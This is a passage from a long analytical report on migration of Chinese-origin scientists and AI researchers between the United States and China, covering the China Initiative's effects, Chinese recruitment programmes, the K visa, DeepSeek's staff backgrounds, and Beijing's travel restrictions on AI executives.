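- 45% of those who had won federal grants had considered avoiding them in future.
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The widely quoted figure that 72% did not feel safe as researchers combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

The sample probably exaggerates the fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, so people who felt threatened were more likely to answer. In a University of Michigan survey of five universities, which had a 32% response rate, 32% of respondents had thought about moving to Asia and 26% about moving elsewhere, such as Canada or Europe. Both figures were close to 47% in the larger survey. The two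 surveys' results were closer on safety, with 59% of respondents to the Michigan survey feeling unsafe.

Of those who did not feel safe, 67% mentioned government investigations and 65% mentioned anti-Asian violence, which had increased during the pandemic, so the prosecutions were not the only cause. But of those who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, a risk that the Hu and Chen cases had drawn attention to.

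Leaving is much harder than considering it, and even in 2021 only about 1,500 people were recorded moving to China, a small fraction of the Chinese-origin scientists in America. The effect on grant applications may matter more, because a professor who stays but stops applying for federal money does less research and trains fewer students.

### Why AI researchers seem to have stayed

Of the 100 AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which seems to contradict the talk of an exodus. Much of the contrast comes from comparing the share of researchers who stay with the number who leave, which can double even while almost everyone stays.

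AI researchers, though, could move to industry instead of leaving the country. Engineering and computing academics were among the most fearful in the survey and the most inclined to avoid federal grants. A biologist who gives up NIH money has few other ways to run a laboratory, but a machine-learning professor can join Google or Nvidia, which pay more and don't ask for federal grant disclosures. Many of the 87 moved from universities to companies between 2019 and 2025. The investigations may therefore have driven more AI researchers out of American universities than out of the country, although the higher pay would have tempted many of them anyway.

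Scientists who returned to China could be very influential. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared Chinese article thanked President Trump for sending such people back, though the chance to run an institute may have been enough to attract Zhu.

The prosecutions also explain little of the limited collaboration between American and Chinese AI researchers. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared the number of joint papers with the number expected from each country's total collaborations. They found that the two countries have worked together less than expected, by a growing margin, since the 2000s.

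### Attempts to revive the programme

Republicans in Congress have tried to restore the programme in two ways. One is a bill from Representative Lance Gooden of Texas that would create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, in the Justice Department. An earlier version passed the House in the previous Congress, according to his office's *Congressman Lance Gooden Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Combat CCP Espionage*. The current bill cleared committee by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026 and reached the House calendar in June, according to wtfvote.us' *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

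Supporters argued in the Congressional Record (2024) that trade theft costs the American economy more than half a trillion dollars a year and that China is behind most of it. Even if that figure is right, the losses are to companies, and checking professors' grant forms would do little to reduce them.

In September 2025 a House committee also tried to use the budget to revive the China Initiative, voting 34 to 28 for spending plans that included an instruction for the Justice Department to bring back the programme's policies. Lawmakers removed the instruction before final passage in January 2026, after objections from 82 groups, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

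Federal and state authorities can investigate scientists with links to China without a new law. In *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, Seth (2026) quotes the lawyer Robert Fisher, who defended Gang Chen, on a "large uptick" in such investigations. Fisher describes searches of clients' homes and stops at the border, but says that most cases have not led to charges. His account does not show how common the investigations are, because a defence lawyer sees only the people who need one. But a count of prosecutions would miss investigations that never reach court, which leave no public record.

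## China's recruitment programmes and the K visa

The Chinese recruitment programmes that worried American investigators began as an attempt to reverse brain drain. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report in *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) that in 1994 the Chinese Academy of Sciences began paying scientists under 45 to return to China. The Ministry of Education followed in 1998 with well-funded professorships. Few scholars would take these full-time, so the ministry created more part-time ones.

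Li Yuanchao, who took over the Communist Party's personnel department in 2007, thought the party could recruit better by mobilising the whole country. The Thousand Talents Plan of 2008 aimed to recruit 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55 from abroad. Cities had to commit publicly to targets. Beijing promised 500 people in five years, and Jinan, a provincial capital, promised 150, more than it could recruit. By 2018 the plan had made 7,000 to 8,000 awards.

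Many recruits did not move to China. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500, 73.5% joined part-time, which required only two or three months a year in China. American officials objected most to these recruits. A scientist who divides the year between two laboratories can transfer knowledge every few months, rather than once as when returning for good, and sometimes the results were funded by an American grant.

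### The branch for young scientists

In 2010 the government added the Young Thousand Talents programme, which required recruits to work in China full-time. It was for scientists and engineers under 40 with a doctorate who had held a research post abroad, normally for at least three years.

If Chen, the machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Hangzhou, had been finishing an American postdoc in 2016, he would have needed a Chinese university to choose him and submit the application. Experts would then have reviewed it, interviewed him and drawn up a preliminary list, from which central government offices would have made the final choice. The university had good reason to take part because the state would pay much of the cost of a new laboratory head. Local governments usually matched the central money, according to *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (Jia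 and Fleisher, 2020).

The table gives the central programme's terms in yuan, of which about seven make a dollar. The figures for the young branch come from Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping Science?*

| | Main plan, full-time | Main plan, part-time | Young branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | 3.5 million | 500,000 | 1–3 million |
| Payment on arrival | 1–1.5 million | none | 500,000 |
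| Pay | 400,000 a year extra | 30,000 a month while in China | comparable with American salaries |

Between 2011 and 2017 the young branch received 16,190 applications and selected 3,589 people. Ash and colleagues looked up everyone selected and found that about 500 had not taken up the post. Of those selected, 39% had earned their doctorates in China and 34% in the United States. Many, like Chen, had therefore done only a postdoc abroad.

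The programme was important, but most scientists who moved from America to China did so without it. About 2,140 recruits took up posts in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 rounds. If a third of them had American doctorates, as in the programme as a whole, that is about 730 people. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on papers to count about 2,500 scientists with Chinese surnames who moved from America to China over the same three years. Even if all 730 were among them, seven in ten moved without this award.

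### Why the programmes went quiet

By 2018, joining a Chinese programme could attract the FBI's attention, although it was not in itself a crime in America. CSET reports that the Communist Party responded to the scrutiny with a gag order. In 2019 the government merged five branches of the plan, including its youth branch, under a new name and stopped publishing the names of successful applicants. The US Defense Department eventually stopped updating its lists of Chinese programmes because the names changed so often.

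The US government has also made it harder for many scientists to join Chinese programmes part-time. The Department of Energy barred its staff and contractors from certain foreign programmes in 2019, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 in effect makes researchers choose between federal funding and Chinese recruitment programmes.

Recruitment continued. A Reuters investigation from August 2023, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2023), identified the main replacement as Qiming ("Enlightenment"), a programme overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Reuters drew on more than 500 government documents and three people with knowledge of the matter. Qiming recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and does not announce its awards. Signing bonuses were typically 3 to 5 million yuan, six to ten times what the young branch had paid.

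Some of the money went to intermediaries. The city of Huzhou offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for a successful Qiming nomination, and one headhunter's advertisement promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" for referrals. Both rewards depended on the programme accepting the candidate, but accepted candidates did not always move to China. Zhuji, a small city in the same province, reported more than 200 applicants in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back.

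The largest advertised sums are a poor guide to what a typical recruit receives. Wenzhou said it could invest up to 200 million yuan in each person it recruited under a provincial scheme, but its total 2022 budget for that scheme and similar ones was 85 million yuan.

Young academics now have a public alternative, the Excellent Young Scholars Fund (Overseas). Its 2025 round offered 1 to 3 million yuan over three years to people born in 1985 or later, the same range as the old research grant. Shanghai University of Traditional Chinese Medicine, one of the universities seeking candidates, lists AI among the suitable fields in its notice, *SUTCM invites global talent to join new round* (2025).

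Local governments also compete, and had at least 183 programmes by 2019. The Shanghai district of Hongkou pays employers 50,000 yuan per recruit, according to *Hongkou launches funding for elite and young international talent* (2026). Another district, Pudong, has a scheme for scientists aged 40 or under with a doctorate from one of the world's top 200 universities. The *Application guide for the 2025 Pudong 'Pearl Talent Plan' direct recognition channel* (2025) requires them to have started work in China since January 2024. Paying people who have already arrived may encourage others to follow, but counting the recipients would greatly overstate how many people the scheme had attracted.

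China may be starting to recruit more openly again. *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a report by the American security intelligence company Strider, describes a proposal by the city of Beijing for a "New Thousand Talents Program" to recruit 1,000 leading scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells warnings about such schemes, so its account of how far the plan has advanced needs confirmation.

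### Who accepted the young scientists' award

China published the young branch's lists until 2017, so researchers could track the people on them. The best-known study, by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, appeared in *Science* in January 2023. From the 721 people chosen between 2011 and 2013, they selected 339 who had earned doctorates abroad, accepted the award and then done research in China for at least five years, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. They compared them with 73 people who had turned the award down.

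The figures below describe both groups before the recruits moved. They come from Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, except for the number of returnees, which the summary gives as 399, probably by mistake.

| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
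| Rank by output among early-career scientists in America with Chinese surnames | top 15% | top 10% |

The people who accepted were strong researchers, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programmes. The two groups differed modestly in papers but much more in jobs, which suggests that the award was competing with faculty posts abroad. Applying the percentages to the group sizes gives about 47 people with such posts among those who accepted and 65 among those who declined. Roughly four in ten people with a faculty post abroad therefore took the award, compared with 97% of those without one. The exact shares are uncertain because the study left out recruits who gave up within five years, but that could not account for a difference this large.

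The programme offered independence to postdocs working in someone else's laboratory, but it had much less to offer assistant professors at good American universities, who were already independent. Shi and colleagues suggest that the best researchers stayed for the scientific culture in the United States. They may equally have stayed because they had students, grants and a mortgage there, and the study doesn't separate these reasons.

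The study probably understates how many of the very best scientists stayed abroad. The 73 had all been nominated by a Chinese university, so they had at least considered moving. Neither group includes scientists abroad who never responded to recruiters.

### What the returnees published

Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early publication record but had stayed in academia abroad. They followed both for seven years after the move, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). The 73 who declined would be a poor comparison group for the returnees' later work, because most already had laboratories.

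The returnees published 27% more papers than their matches, and the gain held in high-impact journals. They were first author slightly less often but had 2.4 times as many last-author papers. In the experimental sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. Adjusting for differences in funding and team size reduced the ratio from 2.4 to 1.4. The gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, which need equipment and staff, and did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics.

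China recruited able postdocs and gave them money and students, which let them run their own laboratories. Many of the comparable scientists who stayed abroad were still working on other people's projects. These results reflect the shortage of money and posts for young scientists in America as much as they reflect Chinese policy.

The 27% is less certain than the change in role. Ash and colleagues studied all the rounds up to 2017 and compared recruits with similar scholars who had not joined. They found that recruits' output fell for about three years after the move and then recovered, with no overall gain after six years. An earlier abstract from the same team, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021), had reported a large boost for recruits and a loss of about 2% for their new colleagues. Seven months later, after matching recruits more closely to comparable scholars,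 the team found no boost for recruits and a gain for their colleagues. Results that change this much with the comparison group do not support a precise figure. But Ash and colleagues also found that recruits published more often as last author with junior co-authors, so the move to independence appears in both studies.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. A Chinese university and an expert panel had picked the returnees, perhaps for promise not yet visible in their early papers. The returnees had also chosen to run a laboratory, which some of their matches may never have wanted to do. The adjustment for funding and team size is also only suggestive, because better scientists attract more of both.

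The study's largest gap is that it doesn't show how many of the 339 would have gone home anyway. Jia and Fleisher come closer to an answer with data on 953 people whom leading Chinese mathematics departments hired between 2000 and 2017. After the programme began, the share of new hires with doctorates from the world's top 50 departments outside China nearly tripled, and at the most elite universities it almost quadrupled, from 7.4%. But only about a fifth of the post-2010 hires in their main sample held the award. New hires' prior publications also increased much more at two elite departments that recruited no award holders before 2016 than at the five that did. Better candidates were evidently coming to China for other reasons too, such as higher university salaries.

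Jia and Fleisher also found that existing mathematicians published less after the award holders arrived, but the 2022 analysis by Ash and colleagues found gains across many fields. It is still unclear whether recruits help their colleagues.

Shi and colleagues matched returnees with people who stayed in academia. This is a particular problem for AI, because AI researchers can also move to companies, as many in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up did. An award that is more attractive than an American postdoc may be much less attractive than a job at Google.

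### A visa without an employer

Chinese citizens can return home without a visa. The government adopted the decree creating the K visa for foreigners on 16 July 2025, and it took effect on 1 October. State media contrasted the visa with the $100,000 American H-1B fee, but the decree predates the fee by two months.

In the English version of the decree, *The Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Administration* (2025), the K visa is for "foreign young scientific and technological talents" who meet criteria that the authorities will set. According to KPMG's *China introduces new K visa to attract young foreign STEM talents* (2025), applicants can qualify either by holding a bachelor's degree or higher in a science or engineering subject from a well-known university or research institution, in China or abroad, or by teaching or doing research at such an institution.

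K visa applicants do not need a Chinese employer or an invitation. Holders also get more entries, longer validity and longer stays than on the 12 existing types of ordinary visa, according to the Beijing government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025). They may take part in educational, scientific and cultural exchange and in business, including starting a company. Ordinary employment is not on that list, so a holder who finds a job may still need a work permit, which an employer applies for. Those permits are getting harder to obtain because the salaries needed to qualify are rising, according to China Briefing's *China Foreigner's Work Permit Salary Benchmarks* (2026).

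Unlike the H-1B, the K visa does not tie its holder to an employer, but it also does not clearly permit work. Its main attraction is the chance to visit, look around and negotiate before committing to an employer.

The announcement was unpopular in China. By the day before the launch, a hashtag about the visa had more than 60 million views on the social network Weibo, according to the news site Domino Theory. Young people feared an influx of mediocre foreign graduates when there were already too few jobs for Chinese ones. Some comments were hostile to Indians in particular, because the press had described the visa as an alternative to the H-1B. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, replied that China had too few foreigners, not too many.

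The visa has hardly been used, as far as anyone can tell. That autumn, the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo advised callers in a hurry not to apply for it, and Shanghai's immigration office told a recruiter that it had received no detailed instructions. In December, QOSHE's *Not China's H-1B* (2025), a reposted article from The Diplomat, found the K visa missing from the official application centre's list. Seven months after the launch, a guide from an Armenian law firm reported that the authorities had published neither an age limit nor a full list of documents. They had also released no figures for applications or approvals.

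Officials may be delaying because of the backlash, or they may never have meant the visa for ordinary graduates. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Domino Theory that the visa was probably aimed at people of Chinese descent in America and Europe. Lin would be an obvious candidate if she became an American citizen, since Chinese law would then treat her as a foreigner. She could come to Shanghai and talk to several universities before any of them sponsored her. But she will be in her late thirties or older by 2040, and without a published age limit she could not know whether she still qualified as young.

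### Why few foreigners come

China's gains have come almost entirely from its own graduates. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 41% of authors worked in China, but researchers with foreign first degrees accounted for only one or two of those percentage points. For each US-origin researcher in China, 30 Chinese-origin researchers worked in America. The papers predate the K visa, so these figures reflect earlier recruitment. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that they may also miss the effect of recent American visa rules and research cuts.

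Chinese state media are more optimistic. People's Daily Online's *"China Magnet" attracts growing interest from global talent* (2026) reports that industries such as AI and robotics are attracting growing numbers of foreign professionals. That could be true of engineers and managers but not of leading researchers, and evidence of interest is easier to find than evidence that people have moved.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Damien Ma, who led the 2025 count, considers pay at the leading Chinese companies comparable to Silicon Valley's, and the recruitment grants are generous by the standards of American universities. Yet the National Academies cite a finding by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, that the country has had little success recruiting good people with no existing link to it.

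Some of the reasons Chinese scientists return home do not apply to foreign scientists. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese government research institute RIETI, lists cultural identity and a sense of taking part in national development alongside financial incentives. Chinese scientists also speak the language. A foreign professor can often supervise students in English, but grant applications, hospital visits and a child's schooling are harder without Chinese.

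The number of foreigners who speak enough Chinese to get by is falling, at least among Americans. *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) cites a report that fewer than 2,000 were there in 2026, down from about 11,000 in 2019. Some young Americans stay away because they fear that time in China will later keep them from getting a security clearance, according to The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026). An American researcher who took a Chinese recruitment award would face a more immediate consequence, the loss of eligibility for federal research funding.

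China's offer is also weak on permanent residence. An American postdoc is badly paid but can lead to a green card. Few foreigners get the Chinese equivalent, and the K visa promises no route to it. The R visa, which China has offered to top-level specialists since 2013, brings a residence permit of up to five years, but a family still depends on renewal to stay longer.

Politics deters some Chinese-born scientists as well. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that many Chinese chip experts abroad were wary of returning. One of them said the experts had "no idea if the programs could change overnight or lose government support". Chinese chip companies offered some worried scientists jobs in their foreign offices instead.

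No study has measured how much each of these obstacles matters. The K visa removes only the need for an employer, which was probably the smallest obstacle for leading researchers because Chinese universities are eager to sponsor them.

### Names in the news

Newspapers regularly list scientists who have left America for China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (July 2026) includes several in AI and chips. Ling Haibin, who helped create the first plant-identification app, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Liang Jie, a computer vision specialist, also returned, and a memory-chip expert joined a Chinese company. Jiang Jianfeng, a semiconductor researcher, went from MIT to Peking University and was supervising doctoral students 18 months after finishing his own doctorate; most academics wait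 eight to ten years. His case closely resembles the pattern Shi and colleagues found.

The most famous name on the list is Omar Yaghi, a Jordanian-born chemist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry and joined Tsinghua University to lead a centre that uses AI in research. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist convicted of lying about his Chinese contract, had already taken a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025. Recruiting both is a success for Tsinghua, but it doesn't change the conference figures on foreigners.

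The newspaper says it chose the ten because their stories "resonated with our readers", and it puts the total for the first half of 2026 at "dozens", from Britain and America together. Xie and colleagues counted 1,490 scientists moving from America to China in 2021, so even 100 names in six months would be a small fraction of a normal flow. The number of names could double because editors had become more interested in the subject, even if departures stayed the same or fell.

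Such lists also leave out everyone who moved the other way or who received a Chinese offer and stayed. They can group different kinds of moves together. The July list includes a move from Cambridge to Hong Kong, and a title at a Chinese university can mean anything from a full-time job to a few weeks of work a year.

A reliable count of recruits requires a complete list of awards, like the one Shi and colleagues used, and a check of where each person worked several years later. China stopped publishing those lists after the 2017 round, so nobody outside the government can repeat the study for Qiming.

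## Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek's staff, senior returnees and limits on travel

Chinese AI companies recruit with their own money, so the people they hire seldom appear on government award lists. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, is easier to study than most because its papers credit many people, including data annotators and compliance staff. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Two researchers at Stanford University set out to find where the people behind R1 had trained.

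### Tracing the authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, listed the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that groups research papers by author, and used the institutions and dates recorded there to reconstruct where each person had worked and in what order. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, adding the two papers DeepSeek had released since.

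If Chen, the machine-learning researcher from Hangzhou, had joined DeepSeek after his American postdoc, his profile would show China, then the United States, then China again. A colleague who earned a master's degree in Boston but published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
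| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in America | 9 | 13 |
| Credited on every paper | 31 | 31 |

The percentages are shares of the authors with known institutions. In the update, 70.3% of "internationally mobile" authors had ended up in China. If "internationally mobile" means everyone with a foreign institution on record, that is nearly 90 of 126 people. The 80 with an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations.

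Zegart and Johnston draw two conclusions for American policy: the United States trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces leading AI researchers who never pass through the United States. The evidence for the second is much better, although the update partly counts against it. Between the two editions, the number of authors with known institutions rose by 70 and the number with an American affiliation rose by 31. About 44% of the net additions therefore had American ties, compared with 24% of the original group. Either DeepSeek has been hiring more people with American experience, or OpenAlex has been linking more American institutions to DeepSeek's staff.

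### Mistaken identities

The second explanation is a real possibility. OpenAlex acknowledges two common errors in its profiles: splitting one person's papers across several profiles, and merging different people's papers into one. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) notes that common names, abbreviations and differing spellings make authors hard to tell apart. Chinese names are especially difficult because many different names are spelled the same in Latin letters.

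Some of the careers in the 2025 study seem to combine the records of different people. The American employers it lists for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a maker of fuel cells. Zegart and Johnston also count seven authors who went to the United States and stayed. But two of the three they name as examples, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, are credited on all five DeepSeek papers and were almost certainly working for the company in China. The study also records Liang as having moved back and forth between the two countries, although in the usual accounts of his career he studied and worked only in China.

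The records of the 31 people credited on every paper, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, also changed suspiciously. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the 31 people should be the same in both versions, unless the update's stricter rule for including authors altered the list. In the 2025 study, 14 of the 28 with known institutions had never left China, but in the update only ten had never left. Four people may have gained a foreign affiliation while working on DeepSeek's models, but a change in the catalogue is more likely.

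Merging different people's records gives some of them foreign jobs they never had, which makes the share who never left China look too low. Splitting one person's record can hide time abroad, as can a foreign degree that led to no papers, which makes the share look too high. The 85 authors without known institutions add more uncertainty than either problem. The share for all 356 would be 65% if none of those 85 had ever left China and 41% if all of them had. In the 2025 study, those without known institutions had written very little, which suggests that they were junior and less likely to have been abroad, so the true share is probably above half.

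Roughly half of DeepSeek's staff had never worked or studied abroad, though the share may be lower among the engineers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, and about a quarter of them worked at least partly in data annotation, business or compliance, jobs that rarely require a foreign doctorate. Even so, DeepSeek built one of the strongest models of its day with this staff. Those who had never been abroad could still learn from published American research and from colleagues who had spent time in the US.

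Zegart and Johnston's claim that DeepSeek's staff were already well established is less convincing. The Key Team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors listed on OpenAI's o1 report. But the Key Team is a selected group, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, below OpenAI's. Merged profiles would inflate the DeepSeek figures further. By 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had reached 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's papers so heavily.

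### Why the study cannot give a rate of return

The conclusion that American-trained researchers leave the United States has a flaw that better data would not fix, because the study included only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, and very few people do that while living in the United States. A Chinese graduate who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then joined Google could not have appeared in it.

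Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up began with 100 Chinese-origin researchers already at American institutions, of whom 87 stayed and ten went to China. Looking only at the staff of Chinese organisations would have picked up the ten and missed the 87, making it seem that Chinese researchers with American experience nearly always go home. The two findings are compatible because one concerns how many Chinese researchers in America leave, and the other concerns where a Chinese company's staff have been.

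The same problem undermines the finding that a longer stay in America did not make researchers more likely to remain there. Most of the 13 authors who had spent at least five years in the country went back to China, but the study included them only because they had worked for a Chinese company. Testing whether long stays lead people to settle would require following everyone who arrived in a given year, wherever they ended up.

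Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a brief based on the first study, calls reverse brain drain a "key mechanism for strategic knowledge transfer". The catalogue shows where people were but doesn't show what they learned there. Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in that study, 31 had been in the US for only one year. A single paper can create such a record, which could reflect a short visit, a summer internship or somebody else's work.

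### Three senior returnees

Yang Zhilin's career is an example of what returnees bring to Chinese AI companies. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he worked on language models that could handle longer text. He returned to China to start companies and is now chief executive of Moonshot AI, which first became known for a chatbot that could read very long documents.

Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he led work on neural machine translation and became a vice-president at Google DeepMind. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to run basic research in its AI division, bringing experience of managing large research teams that few people had.

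Yao Shunyu, the youngest of the three, is known for showing how language models can alternate between reasoning and taking actions, an idea behind many of today's AI agents. He moved from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA.

Visas probably do not explain these moves, since researchers with such records have the best chance of an O-1 or a green card. Each of the three took charge of research across a company or a large part of it, authority he had not had in America. Pay and family may also have mattered, but unlike job titles, they are usually not public.

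People earlier in their careers give a wider range of reasons. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, where ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths, a Chinese student at Princeton told KrASIA, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student was considering ByteDance over Microsoft's Beijing laboratory because of a rumour that the laboratory's staff could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. A doctoral student in Texas thought that O-1 visa holders should be safe but was unsure what President Trump would do. People can also work for ByteDance without returning to China, at its offices in San Jose and Seattle.

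Political discomfort can also lead researchers to change employers within the United States. A different Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The two Chinese AI researchers named Yao Shunyu changed jobs within months of each other, which illustrates how hard it can be for an automated catalogue to tell researchers apart.

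### Is there a wave of returns?

*The returnees*, a Business Times article (Liu, 2026), describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The number is probably growing, but its importance depends on the size of the field. Based on the shares Carnegie China found, roughly 3,700 Chinese-origin researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 worked in the United States.

If the 3,700 left at the same rate as Sheehan and Zhuang's group, and in the same proportions to each destination, about 85 would go each year, 65 of them to China. Newspapers could name a new returnee every week without any change in the rate. If the rate doubled, about 130 a year would go to China, and more than 95% of the 3,700 would still be in place a year later.

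The number is probably higher than 65, because many of the 3,700 are students, who move more than established researchers do. The Texas student estimated that 30% of the Chinese AI researchers around them go back. This is one person's impression, but The Economist's count of conference authors found a similar and rising share. Most likely, more new graduates are going home while most established researchers stay. A few prominent moves like Wu's fit this pattern and do not amount to an exodus of senior staff.

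### Chinese-trained staff in American laboratories

The most expensive American recruitment of 2025 also relied on Chinese talent. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June, he named 11 new researchers. All were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan. The leaked list of the lab's staff, on which half the researchers were from China, is the better guide, because 11 people are too few for a reliable percentage and birthplace can differ from the country of a first degree.

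Meta's dependence extends beyond one laboratory. The company received about 6,300 H-1B approvals that year, second only to Amazon, and new staff in its AI division hear a joke that they need two languages, Meta's in-house programming language and Mandarin. While Meta can recruit from China and everywhere else, DeepSeek recruits almost entirely from people with a Chinese background. Of the 201 authors with known institutions in the first study, 197 had a Chinese affiliation, and some of the other four may have been misidentified.

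American companies accept a security risk in return. Sheehan told KrASIA that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that it is hard to imagine thefts large enough to match that contribution. He is probably right about the total, but a government deciding whom to screen has to weigh the risk from particular people in particular jobs, and one stolen training method could be worth far more than an average researcher's output. The evidence of such theft by employees is thin. Metz and Tan's example is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, and restrictions on hiring would not have prevented that breach.

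Metz and Tan also report that, according to alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers, American and Chinese researchers had written more joint papers since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers, and Meta on at least 28. Gallo and colleagues found less collaboration than expected, but the findings are compatible because the two countries publish so much AI research that even a low rate of collaboration produces many joint papers.

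### China's limits on leaving

Chinese companies are trying to bring researchers home, while the Chinese government has been making it harder for some of them to leave again. Only one of the measures below is a published law.

| Date | Measure | Who is affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to avoid trips to the US and its allies | Leading AI founders and researchers | Official guidance, known from press reports |
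| Early 2026 | Approval for foreign travel, passports held by employers | Senior AI staff at DeepSeek, then at other private companies | Unpublished, known from press reports |
| March 2026 | Ban on leaving during an investigation | Two founders of the start-up Manus | Official order, known from press reports |
| 15 September 2026 | Ban on leaving for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
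| September 2026 | Approval for families' foreign travel | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unpublished, known from press reports |

The Wall Street Journal first reported the 2025 guidance. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang gave the warnings but did not formally ban travel, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. They feared that experts might reveal information about Chinese technology, or that the United States might detain the experts and use them as leverage in negotiations. Executives who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Liang declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February.

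The controls tightened in 2026. Senior researchers at DeepSeek, and later at other private companies, had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing has held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies for years, but that doing this at private AI companies is new. It is unclear whether the rule depends on seniority or the kind of work.

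In late September, officials told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, adds that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, reports that Beijing plans to add more people over time. All these accounts of the 2026 controls relay Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. The general pattern is credible because it extends a long-standing practice, but the number of people affected is unknown.

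### The Manus case

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. Its founders started the business in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion and said Manus would close its Chinese operations. Chinese officials opened a review, noting that the start-up still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

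In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules, then told them they could travel within China but not leave it. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) and Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) both take this from the Financial Times, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. Both men were based in Singapore.

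China then ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again and warned that some users could lose data. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the outcome a rare reversal of a prominent cross-border technology deal. Whether the founders can now leave China is unclear.

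Moving a company's headquarters to Singapore and living there does not put Chinese founders beyond Beijing's reach. The founders in this case still had to go back to China for a meeting, and officials could then keep them there.
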